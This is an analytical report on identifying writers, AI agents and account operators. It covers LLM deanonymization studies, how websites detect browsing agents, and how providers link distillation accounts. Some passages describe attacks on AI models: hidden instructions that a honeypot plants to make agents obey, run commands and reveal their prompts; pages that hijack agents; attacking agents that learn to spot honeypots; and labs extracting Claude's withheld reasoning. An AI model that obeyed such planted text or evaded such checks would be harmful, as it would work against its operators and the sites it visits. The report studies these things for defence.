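Repeating the question is another way to check an identification. In five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable usually named someone different each time when it was wrong. It gave the same name all five times for 33% of the comments, but even then it was right only 77% of the time.

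### Where recognition fails

Models almost never identify little-known authors. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Fable identified the author for 4% of the stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but for all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

Short texts are also harder to attribute. Fable correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Among the six researchers' contributions, it correctly attributed 68% of full reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so length may not explain the whole difference.

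People are even harder to identify from their writing when AI wrote the text. The detector Pangram classified about half of the signed peer reviews as AI-generated, and Fable identified the reviewer in only 3.5% of these. It identified 24% of the reviewers whose text was partly AI-written and 45% of those whose text appeared to be entirely human-written.

### Subject matter and style

A model may name an author based on the prose or on who is known to work on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 new papers that appeared to be human-written. They asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem, and counted an answer as correct if either was a co-author. Opus 5.5 was correct for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was correct for 76%.

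Subject matter therefore accounts for much of the success on papers, but for little of it on reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself and 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract. Reviews can also contain other clues, such as citations of the reviewer's own work. Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves. However, only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained such a citation, and Fable still named 17% of the other reviewers.

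The models' explanations usually cite both content and style. Fable identified one reviewer for a *Nature* journal from his description of himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist point about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The specialist point reduced the candidates to a few people, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of those. For a short story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable cited her typical themes and her sentence fragments with missing subjects. Either writer might well have been harder to recognise on a different subject.

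### Disguise and imitation

A writer who wants to stay anonymous can ask a model to rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues had Argon revise each text twice, instructing it to keep the meaning and make the author's style harder to identify. They then asked Opus 5.5 again who wrote each text.

| Text | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
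| Signed peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting protected the six researchers fairly well but did little for papers, where the ideas and citations survive a change of wording. It also did little for famous writers. Of the 34 stories by writers it knew very well, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards. The study did not run this test with Fable, which is better at recognising authors, so rewriting may already protect writers less than these figures suggest.

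Style can also mislead an investigator because a model that recognises a writer can imitate them. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. It then tried to identify who had written each imitation. It attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and could recognise from real comments. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool a person, but someone could use this method to plant false evidence against a well-known user, and a second model's opinion might seem to confirm it.

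### Matching accounts across sites

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the person behind an account from its posting history, which gave them far more information than a single text would. They either searched the web or compared the account with a pool of candidates. They relied mainly on what people reveal about their lives, which stylometry traditionally tries to exclude.

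They first took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to find the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

For larger tests, the researchers used a fixed pool of candidates and a method with four steps:

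1. Extract: a model summarises each account's posts into facts such as profession, location and interests.
2. Search: software converts the summaries to embeddings and finds the 100 candidates most similar to the target.
3. Reason: one model picks the likeliest candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the pair.
4. Calibrate: the investigator keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

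The researchers used the method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found the right account for 45% of the profiles when the threshold was set so that 99% of the reported matches were correct. Searching by embeddings alone found 4%, and an older method, adapted from one for identifying Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

People are much easier to identify when they reveal more. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision (nine in ten reported matches were correct), they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

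These tests probably overstate success against people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts, and two halves of one person's history are likely to be more alike than a main account and a secret one. Every target in the main tests also had a true match in the pool, which an investigator cannot count on. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

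Precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR].

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, TPR is the share the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the method still reports one. Suppose TPR is 50%, FMR is 2% and FPIR is 1%. If every target has a match, 96% of the reported matches are correct. If only one target in 100 has a match, 33% are correct.

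The researchers report that one version of their method would find 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their data are not enough to support this claim. By the formula, FPIR would have to be no more than about one in a million, but the researchers estimated it from only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the method made no false matches among those 5,000, the true FPIR could be as high as six in 10,000, and fewer than 2% of the matches it returned would then be correct.

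### Prompts to an assistant

An AI provider trying to recognise a returning customer usually has much less text than these researchers had. Desai and colleagues used only Reddit comments of at least 200 words. Pham and colleagues found that users write a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The median is 58 in SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents.

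Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could recognise its registered customers when they return through a service that hides their identity. They converted each anonymous conversation to an embedding and looked for the most similar earlier conversation by a known user. They set the similarity threshold for a match so that 10% of users who were not in the records would have at least one conversation wrongly matched. At that threshold, the method correctly identified 50% to 75% of about 30 known SWE-Chat users at least once, but at most about 10% of known WildChat users.

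The WildChat result is better than random guessing but too weak to act on. If known and unknown users were equally common, at least half of the method's identifications would be wrong. The SWE-Chat result is much stronger, perhaps because programmers keep returning to the same project. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but an embedding still reflects what a project is about. The method may therefore partly recognise the project, which several colleagues could share.

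Rewriting the prompts barely reduced the share of users the method identified. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising a single conversation is enough to identify a user, so a defence has to work on every conversation.

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports a higher figure for WildChat. The researchers took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users, with a median prompt length of 98 characters, and trained a classifier on most of them. It identified the right user for 64% of the remaining prompts, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But every prompt in this test came from a user on the list, and performance was much worse when the writer might be someone else. The lowest equal error rate was 38%, and with false positives limited to 1%, the best word-based method recognised only 17% of genuine users' prompts.

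Even the 64% accuracy may reflect subject matter more than style. The classifier relied mainly on words and pairs of words, so it could identify anyone who kept asking about the same topic. The researchers also did not filter out repeated templates. A classifier that used only ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, was right 25% of the time. When a model paraphrased the prompts, the main classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 43%.

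Patel and colleagues conclude that users' styles are highly distinctive, but they base this on a statistic that measures the gap between genuine users' and strangers' scores, not which group scores higher. The AUC for the same style features was 0.276, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This means that a stranger's prompt usually resembled some known user's prompts more closely than a genuine user's prompt resembled their own earlier ones.

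Many prompts also contain little of the customer's own writing. People paste in contracts, emails and error messages, and software adds text automatically. Pham and colleagues had to remove system prompts and tool descriptions from the SWE-Chat data before they could study the programmers. Other customers ask one model to write a prompt for another, and Fable did worst on AI-written text. The success rates for reviews and long comments are therefore a poor guide to how often a provider could identify its customers from their prompts.

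### Age, intent and state of mind

Tone might also reveal traits such as age without identifying the writer. OpenAI estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18 and gives likely minors a more restricted service. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals the system uses, which are how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses. Neither page mentions tone or writing style, so even if the system is accurate, that would not show that tone reveals age.

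OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect", but neither page gives an error rate. The only figure comes from the press: The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder also reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would affect around 12 million of them. OpenAI was still developing the system at the time, so the rate may have changed.

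The system also placed some adults in the teenage version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, which gives no rate. OpenAI defaults to the more restricted version when a user's age is uncertain, which protects more minors but misclassifies more adults. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the system detects 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. About a third of the users it flags would then be adults. Misclassified adults can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, but they lose some privacy by doing so.

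There is less evidence on whether writing reveals intent or state of mind. OpenAI lets parents receive a notification if ChatGPT detects "signs of acute distress" in a teenager's use, but does not say in its post how often these alerts are right. The studies of authorship tested only who wrote a text or which account it came from. Models often mentioned tone when explaining their guesses about Reddit users, but as a clue to identity.

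A person's tone also changes with the task. Patel and colleagues point out that someone asking for code tends to write shorter and more commanding sentences than the same person asking a factual question. A provider might mistake those commands for anger. Intent is even harder to infer, since a fraudster can ask politely for a template letter and an honest customer can swear out of frustration with a broken spreadsheet.

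It is also difficult to test whether a system can detect intent. Researchers can check a guess about authorship against a signature and a guess about age against a passport, but they have no such record of what someone meant by a prompt. Human judges would have only the same words to go on. Evidence of what the person did next would be better, but a provider rarely sees it.

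## Telling AI agents from people and scripts

A visitor to a website may be a person, a script or an AI agent. A script repeats steps that a programmer wrote in advance. In an agent, a language model reads each page, as code or a screenshot, and decides what to click or type. Other software then carries out the decision in a real browser. Website owners want to tell these visitors apart so they can treat them differently. A shop may welcome an agent that a customer has sent to buy shoes, but not a script that tries stolen passwords.

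Agents are still rare on most sites. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) covers 9.8 million visitors recorded over 30 days by the detection service of Packer's company. The service classified 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents acting for a person, or about one in 300 of the visitors that were not bots. The true share may be higher, since the service can count only the agents it recognises.

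Many websites barely check whether their visitors are automated. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

### Network and browser characteristics

Before a visitor does anything on a page, the site can see its IP address, how it set up the encrypted connection, and its user agent, a line of text that names the browser. These details can expose a simple script that downloads pages without a browser. They are less useful for detecting agents, because most agents run in ordinary Chromium browsers, the family that includes Chrome. Some agents also run on the user's own computer and share its home IP address. Researchers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for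 example, uses traffic timing, connection details and behaviour on the page to tell one agent from another.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured how much browser features and behavioural features each contribute. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The F1 score was 0.82 with browser features alone and 0.999 with behavioural features alone.

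Browser features did badly because they mostly describe the computer. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use all had the same fingerprint, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. Agents that run in the cloud were easier to recognise because their machines are unusual. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri.

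No agent shared a browser fingerprint with a student, but the researchers warn against relying on this because the agents and the students used different computers. An agent running on a student's laptop might well have the same fingerprint as the student.

### Typing, pointing and scrolling

The agents entered text in very different ways.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Time each key is held | Gap before the next key |
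|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Comet | Pastes it | – | – |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes it with Ctrl+V | 67 ms | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills in the field directly, but types if told to | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Browser Use | Types | 10 ms | 5 ms |
| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters and fills in the rest | 11 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Types | 53 ms | 1 ms |
| Students | Mostly type | Much longer and more varied | Much longer and more varied |

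Manus holds its keys for longer than the other agents that type, but it takes only about 54 milliseconds per character, or roughly 220 words a minute. The students also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Some agents move the pointer to a target without crossing the space between, and agents scroll down the page in jumps, while people scroll smoothly.

Contradictions between layers, such as the reported operating system and the keyboard input, can also help identify an agent. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of Cmd+V.

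Most of these habits come from the software around the model. Skyvern's source code, for example, sets the 20-character limit and a 10-millisecond gap between keys. A behavioural signature like this therefore identifies the agent product, and identifying the model inside it takes other methods, such as test questions. The signature comes from software, so a developer could change it with one update. A user can change it too. When the agents were instructed to type rather than paste in the forum task, Claude switched to typing.

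The study included no ordinary scripts, so it does not show that typing and pointing behaviour can distinguish scripts from agents. The two may not differ in this behaviour, because both can use the same tools to control a browser. The agent Skyvern, for example, uses Playwright, a common program for browser automation. Superhuman typing is good evidence that software is doing the typing, but weak evidence that a language model is directing it.

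The near-perfect scores also need to be confirmed in a larger test. With browser and behavioural features combined, the classifier made no errors, but only about 109 of the test visits were by people. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of people would still make no errors on 109 visits about a third of the time. At Packer's base rate, a million visitors who are not bots would include about 3,500 agents. A 1% false-positive rate would flag nearly 10,000 people along with those agents, so only about a quarter of the flagged visitors would be agents.

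FP-Agent detected all seven agents in a test where the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, detected one. FP-Agent had the advantage of training on those seven agents. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover few agents, tasks and computers, and that future agents may behave more like people.

### The order of pages

A person who logs in to a site normally loads a page first, and the site stores cookies in the browser. Cequence (2026), a company that sells bot detection, describes automated clients that went straight to the login. It blocked 3.51 million login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, 3.09 million of them because of the missing browser session and unusual handling of cookies. Those 3.09 million attempts had only 118 distinct fingerprints.

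Cequence calls these clients "agent-driven", but an ordinary script that sends stolen passwords would also lack a browser session. An agent in a real browser usually collects cookies as a person does. Navigation order is therefore a good way to detect software that bypasses the browser, whether or not that software uses a model.

### Text that only a language model would act on

Unlike the signals described so far, hidden instructions on a site test directly for a language model, because a script will ignore them but a model may read and obey them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, used this idea to look for AI agents among the hackers attacking a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attacks. Palisade's honeypot was a deliberately vulnerable server that attackers control by typing commands, but the same test could work on a web page.

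The honeypot combined three checks:

1. The server's welcome message, some of its files and its replies to common commands contained instructions addressed to a language model. One version asked the model to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. Another required the name of the first US president as part of the command, which a simple script could not supply.
2. If the visitor complied, the server tried to get it to reveal its original instructions, for instance by asking for a poem about its purpose.
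3. The researchers measured how quickly the visitor responded. In their own trials, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people took several seconds to read and type.

The hidden instructions separate models from scripts, and the timing separates them from people. Neither check is enough alone, because a curious person can follow the instructions and most scripts also respond in under 1.7 seconds. In one session, the visitor obeyed the instructions but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov concluded that this was probably a person.

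In about three months the honeypot logged 8,130,731 interactions and found eight potential agents. An earlier post about the project, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, reports that after 7.6 million interactions, seven visitors had passed only the instruction test and one had passed both tests. The latest count, from a chart on Palisade Research's project website, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, is 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents by December 2025. Three of these agents had also passed the timing test.

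The 14 detections may represent fewer than 14 separate attackers, since they came from seven IP addresses, three of which produced ten of the detections. But the data don't show that only one attacker in a million uses AI, because they count interactions, and a single address accounted for more than 156,000 of those.

The honeypot also misses any agent that does not follow its planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and that some attacking agents can recognise honeypots. One of them, Rouxii, identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, compared with 19% without the list. The timing test is also less reliable for newer models, since one that reasons for ten seconds before each command would look like a person.

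Hidden messages still work on some agents. In October 2026 researchers left one for a fleet of agents that was trying to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service, and the agents replied. The agents made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to find out which gate people use at a zoo. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that Tencent admitted it had been testing them.

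### Impersonation in both directions

A site that trusts the user-agent string can mistake a script for an AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case that Cequence found at an unnamed online marketplace. In one week of October 2026, it received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords.

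There were about one and a half times as many fake visits as genuine agent visits in Cequence's count across five industries that week. Counting agents by name in the combined traffic would therefore have misidentified about three in five visits. Behaviour differed greatly between the fake and genuine visits, however. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products.

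Attackers may pose as well-known AI services because many sites let those services in. Cequence tracked one operator whose scanner posed as 32 AI bots. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* that these included OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, and that the scanner searched for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

The opposite mistake occurred at a large telecom company. The day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, the company began receiving new traffic that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts.

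A browser update showed that this traffic did not come from separate customers. The company's real customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost zero to about 98% in 48 hours. That is hard to explain unless one operator was updating a fleet of browsers. The evidence that the fleet belonged to the newly launched agent is weaker, since it rests largely on timing. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

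All these figures come from a company that sells the detection it describes, and they are hard to check because it doesn't name its customers. The two main cases are still persuasive because each depends on a simple, visible pattern. Other behaviour is harder to judge. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent that moves quickly through an online shop to the checkout may be a customer's assistant or a fraud operation, and would behave the same way in either case.

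### Signed requests

Instead of inferring an agent's identity, a site can ask for proof. A user agent is a declaration that anyone can copy, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, an emerging system for signing automated web requests, works roughly as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
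2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign part of each request. The signature can cover the site's name and an expiry time, so that nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone used a different private key or changed the signed part.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. If the key is secure and the site knows whose it is, the signature verifies the agent's operator, which is far stronger evidence than a behavioural match. Checking signatures would have exposed the fake agent at the marketplace if the real agent always signed its requests and the site rejected unsigned requests made in that agent's name.

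The signature does not show what the agent is being used for or who is giving it instructions, although the operator may be able to find the account behind the request. A thief with a stolen password could direct a signed agent to log in to the victim's account, and the signature would still be valid. A malicious web page can also hijack an honest user's agent with hidden instructions like those in Palisade's honeypot.

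A missing signature is currently weak evidence that an agent is malicious, because signing is voluntary. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs observed between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity. A site that blocked every unsigned agent would turn away nearly all of these sessions. Sites therefore still need behavioural evidence to assess unsigned visitors, and signed ones whose purpose is in doubt.

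## Linking accounts to one operator

A model provider that suspects one operator of running hundreds of accounts has to compare them with one another. Besides the prompts, it can compare how each customer pays, where the requests come from and when they arrive. People who open many accounts tend to leave the same traces in several of them.

### What a provider can see

| Evidence | What may link two accounts | Innocent explanation | How operators avoid it |
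|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card | An employer pays for its staff | Virtual or stolen cards |
| IP address | The same address | A shared office or university network | Proxies |
| Request metadata | The same rare software version or user name | Colleagues use the same program | Removing the metadata |
| Timing | Traffic that starts and stops together | The same working day | Random delays |
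| Volume | One account takes over another's load | A firm reorganises its accounts | Many lightly used accounts |
| Prompt structure | The same unusual template | A template that strangers share | Rewording by a model |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the version of the software that sent it. Anthropic repeatedly cites request metadata when describing distillation but does not say which metadata it uses.

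Professional operators try to hide all these traces. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Some Chinese AI companies also strip out metadata automatically, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hiding on this scale can create new links, because an operator who buys cards and proxy addresses in bulk may get many of them from one supplier, and the AI provider may notice.

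Stolen credentials can link activity to the wrong person. An API key is a secret code that authorises a program's requests and bills them to an account. Anthropic reports that criminals stole a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That activity appeared under the victim's account in the billing records.

### From shared features to a cluster

A shared feature is stronger evidence of a common operator when it is rarer among unrelated accounts. Let *m* be the probability that two accounts run by one operator share the feature, and *u* the probability that two unrelated accounts do. A match multiplies the odds of a common operator by *m*/*u*.

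Suppose that one operator runs 500 of a provider's ten million accounts. If an investigator starts with one of the 500 and picks another account at random, the odds that the same operator runs it are about 1 to 20,000. The investigator then finds some matches, with these invented but plausible values:

| Shared feature | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
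| Unusual prompt template | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 900 |
| Active hours | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The template and the hours together multiply the odds of a common operator by 3,600, but this raises the probability to only about 15%. The card alone raises it to 96%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the features are independent, but they often aren't. If two strangers install the same commercial tool, it may give their accounts the same template, software version and schedule. An investigator who counts these as three independent matches will be far too confident that the accounts share an operator.

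The provider then links every pair of accounts whose odds pass a threshold, and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as a cluster. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a rare user name with C, all three are in the same cluster even though A and C have nothing in common. Chaining helps catch an operator who changes cards every week. But a single bad link, such as a shared address from a popular VPN, can merge two unrelated groups. Investigators can reduce this risk by ignoring features that many accounts share, or by requiring two independent links before they add an account.

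A provider can identify who operates a cluster of accounts only with evidence that connects the cluster to a real person or organisation. One careless login from a company's own network may be enough, because the provider can then attribute every account in the cluster to that company. This makes linking errors serious, since an honest customer grouped with the others by mistake also becomes a suspected agent of the company.

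Even a correct cluster may not reveal who is distilling the model, because its operator may be a relay with many customers.

### The February 2026 campaigns

Anthropic attributed the February 2026 campaigns, which involved 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, to three laboratories "with high confidence". MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What revealed the activity | What named the laboratory |
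|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Concentration on agents, coding and computer vision, across hundreds of accounts | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Concentration on coding and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

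Matching IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from industry partners also supported the attributions.

Usage patterns revealed the activity, but identifying the laboratories took metadata and infrastructure, presumably because any laboratory that wants to train a coding agent will ask for much the same things. DeepSeek's prompts are a partial exception. In some, it asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and Chinese party leaders, which would be useful for training a model to avoid censored subjects. Those prompts narrow the field only to developers who have to satisfy Chinese censors, of whom there are many.

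The evidence linking accounts was probably strongest for DeepSeek, where Anthropic could see shared payments and traffic that seemed to be deliberately balanced across the accounts. Volume would have been a poor way to detect DeepSeek's activity, because 150,000 exchanges is not much for a business customer. Moonshot was harder to spot because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

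Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch by one account would mean little. A simultaneous switch across a large cluster of accounts is better evidence of central control. The campaign also matched MiniMax's product plans, but this is weaker evidence because AI companies release models so often that many campaigns would coincide with some launch.

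The metadata is the most persuasive evidence. If it matches an employee's profile, the employee, or someone using the employee's details, probably sent those requests. But the match does not show that the employer directed every account in the cluster, especially if the requests came through a relay that also served other people. Anthropic may well have evidence that the employer did, such as many employees using the same set of accounts, but it has not published it.

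### Relayed users and shared accounts

Anthropic's September report covers further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
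| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into each request, whatever the task. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A fixed prompt would help a provider recognise the same operation after it moves to new accounts.

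Accounts in one cluster may serve different customers. The accounts in the second pool had a common supplier, but some carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To count Alibaba's exchanges, Anthropic had to separate them from the other companies' requests, and it has not explained how.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model sometimes received Claude's answers, and the labs saved some of these exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the saved conversations through Claude.

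Relayed requests are hard to detect from their wording because real people wrote them for real purposes. Volume may not reveal them either. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. By contrast, Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in a ten-day effort to extract and clean up Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges, or about 280 per account per day.

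The content of relayed requests can also mislead investigators about who runs an account. DeepSeek passed on requests from an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency, including working passwords for a government database. Other relayed requests came from engineers building a police system in China. These people had probably never opened a Claude account, but an investigator who judged the relaying account by its prompts might have concluded that a Russian official ran it.

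Moonshot and DeepSeek also used the same technique. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its reasoning rather than the full text, so that later requests can refer back to it. Both laboratories saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into text. The technique is evidence of distillation, but it does not identify the distiller, since two competitors used it. If one account received a reference and another sent it back, however, that would link the two accounts far more firmly than similar prompts would. Anthropic does not say whether this happened.

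For most of these campaigns, Anthropic does not list the signals it used to identify the laboratory, but its descriptions contain some hints. SenseTime, another of the seven, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to develop internal infrastructure. Such work would involve sending Claude a company's own code, which may contain project names and server addresses.

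Anthropic's evidence on MiniMax is more debatable. Anthropic reports that MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. But any relay in China might specialise in models that its customers cannot buy directly, so the inference depends much more on who owned the relay than on which models it sold. Anthropic does not say how it identified the owner.

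### Two totals for Alibaba

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's September figure of 151 million is more than five times as large, and the company does not explain the difference.

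The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The letter covered 22 April to 5 June and the September figure covers May to July, so they overlap by only five weeks. Growth after 5 June could account for the whole difference. Alibaba would have needed to average between 2.2 and 2.7 million exchanges a day for the rest of June and July, depending on how many of the 28.8 million fell in April. This is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but the campaign would have had to stay close to that peak for eight weeks. Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba after it wrote the letter and added their earlier traffic to the total.

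The accounts also seem to have become busier. The letter's figures imply about 26 exchanges per account per day, while on the peak day more than 3,500 accounts averaged up to about 850 each. An account that busy is easier to notice without linking it to others.

### The US agencies' signals

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September recommends that AI companies watch for three patterns in particular:

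- An account uses far more than its subscription would normally support. A person with a monthly plan has to sleep, but a team or a program sharing the plan can use it around the clock.
- A new account reaches its maximum usage immediately. Most customers start slowly, but a relay that has just lost an account to a ban may give its replacement the full load at once.
- An account that isn't registered to a large business sends requests at the rate of one.

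SecureWorld describes more signals from the advisory, including similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. The agencies also recommend comparing timing across groups of accounts. They single out StepFun, a Chinese laboratory, for sharing premium subscriptions among employees and balancing the load between them.

Innocent customers can produce each of these signals. A company that moves its product from another provider's model to Claude will also reach full volume on its first day, and a researcher running a benchmark may switch models all afternoon. SecureWorld warns that behavioural rules can misjudge such customers, and neither it nor the advisory's summary gives a false-positive rate. The signals are best used to choose accounts for closer inspection. That inspection is especially important because the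 agencies also advise companies to alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them.

The agencies' most useful proposal may be to compare activity across companies. An operator who splits traffic between Anthropic, OpenAI and a cloud platform may look unremarkable to each, and only their combined records would show the full volume. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would organise this exchange between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have.

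Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, a month after R1. The agencies may have meant to include later updates to R1 and V3. That would explain how these Claude models could have contributed, but the stated period would still end before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released.

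The list for Moonshot has problems too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 US models on it, but the agencies list Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and its nickname, Nano Banana, as separate models. They also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it would not require fraudulent accounts. These errors don't disprove the central accusation, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully, and it would be unwise to rely on the advisory for which model contributed to which.

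### Language, targets and pace in espionage cases

Investigators of spies and criminals use the same kinds of evidence, but they rarely have a known company to compare the accounts with. They depend more on the operator's language, choice of victims and pace of work.

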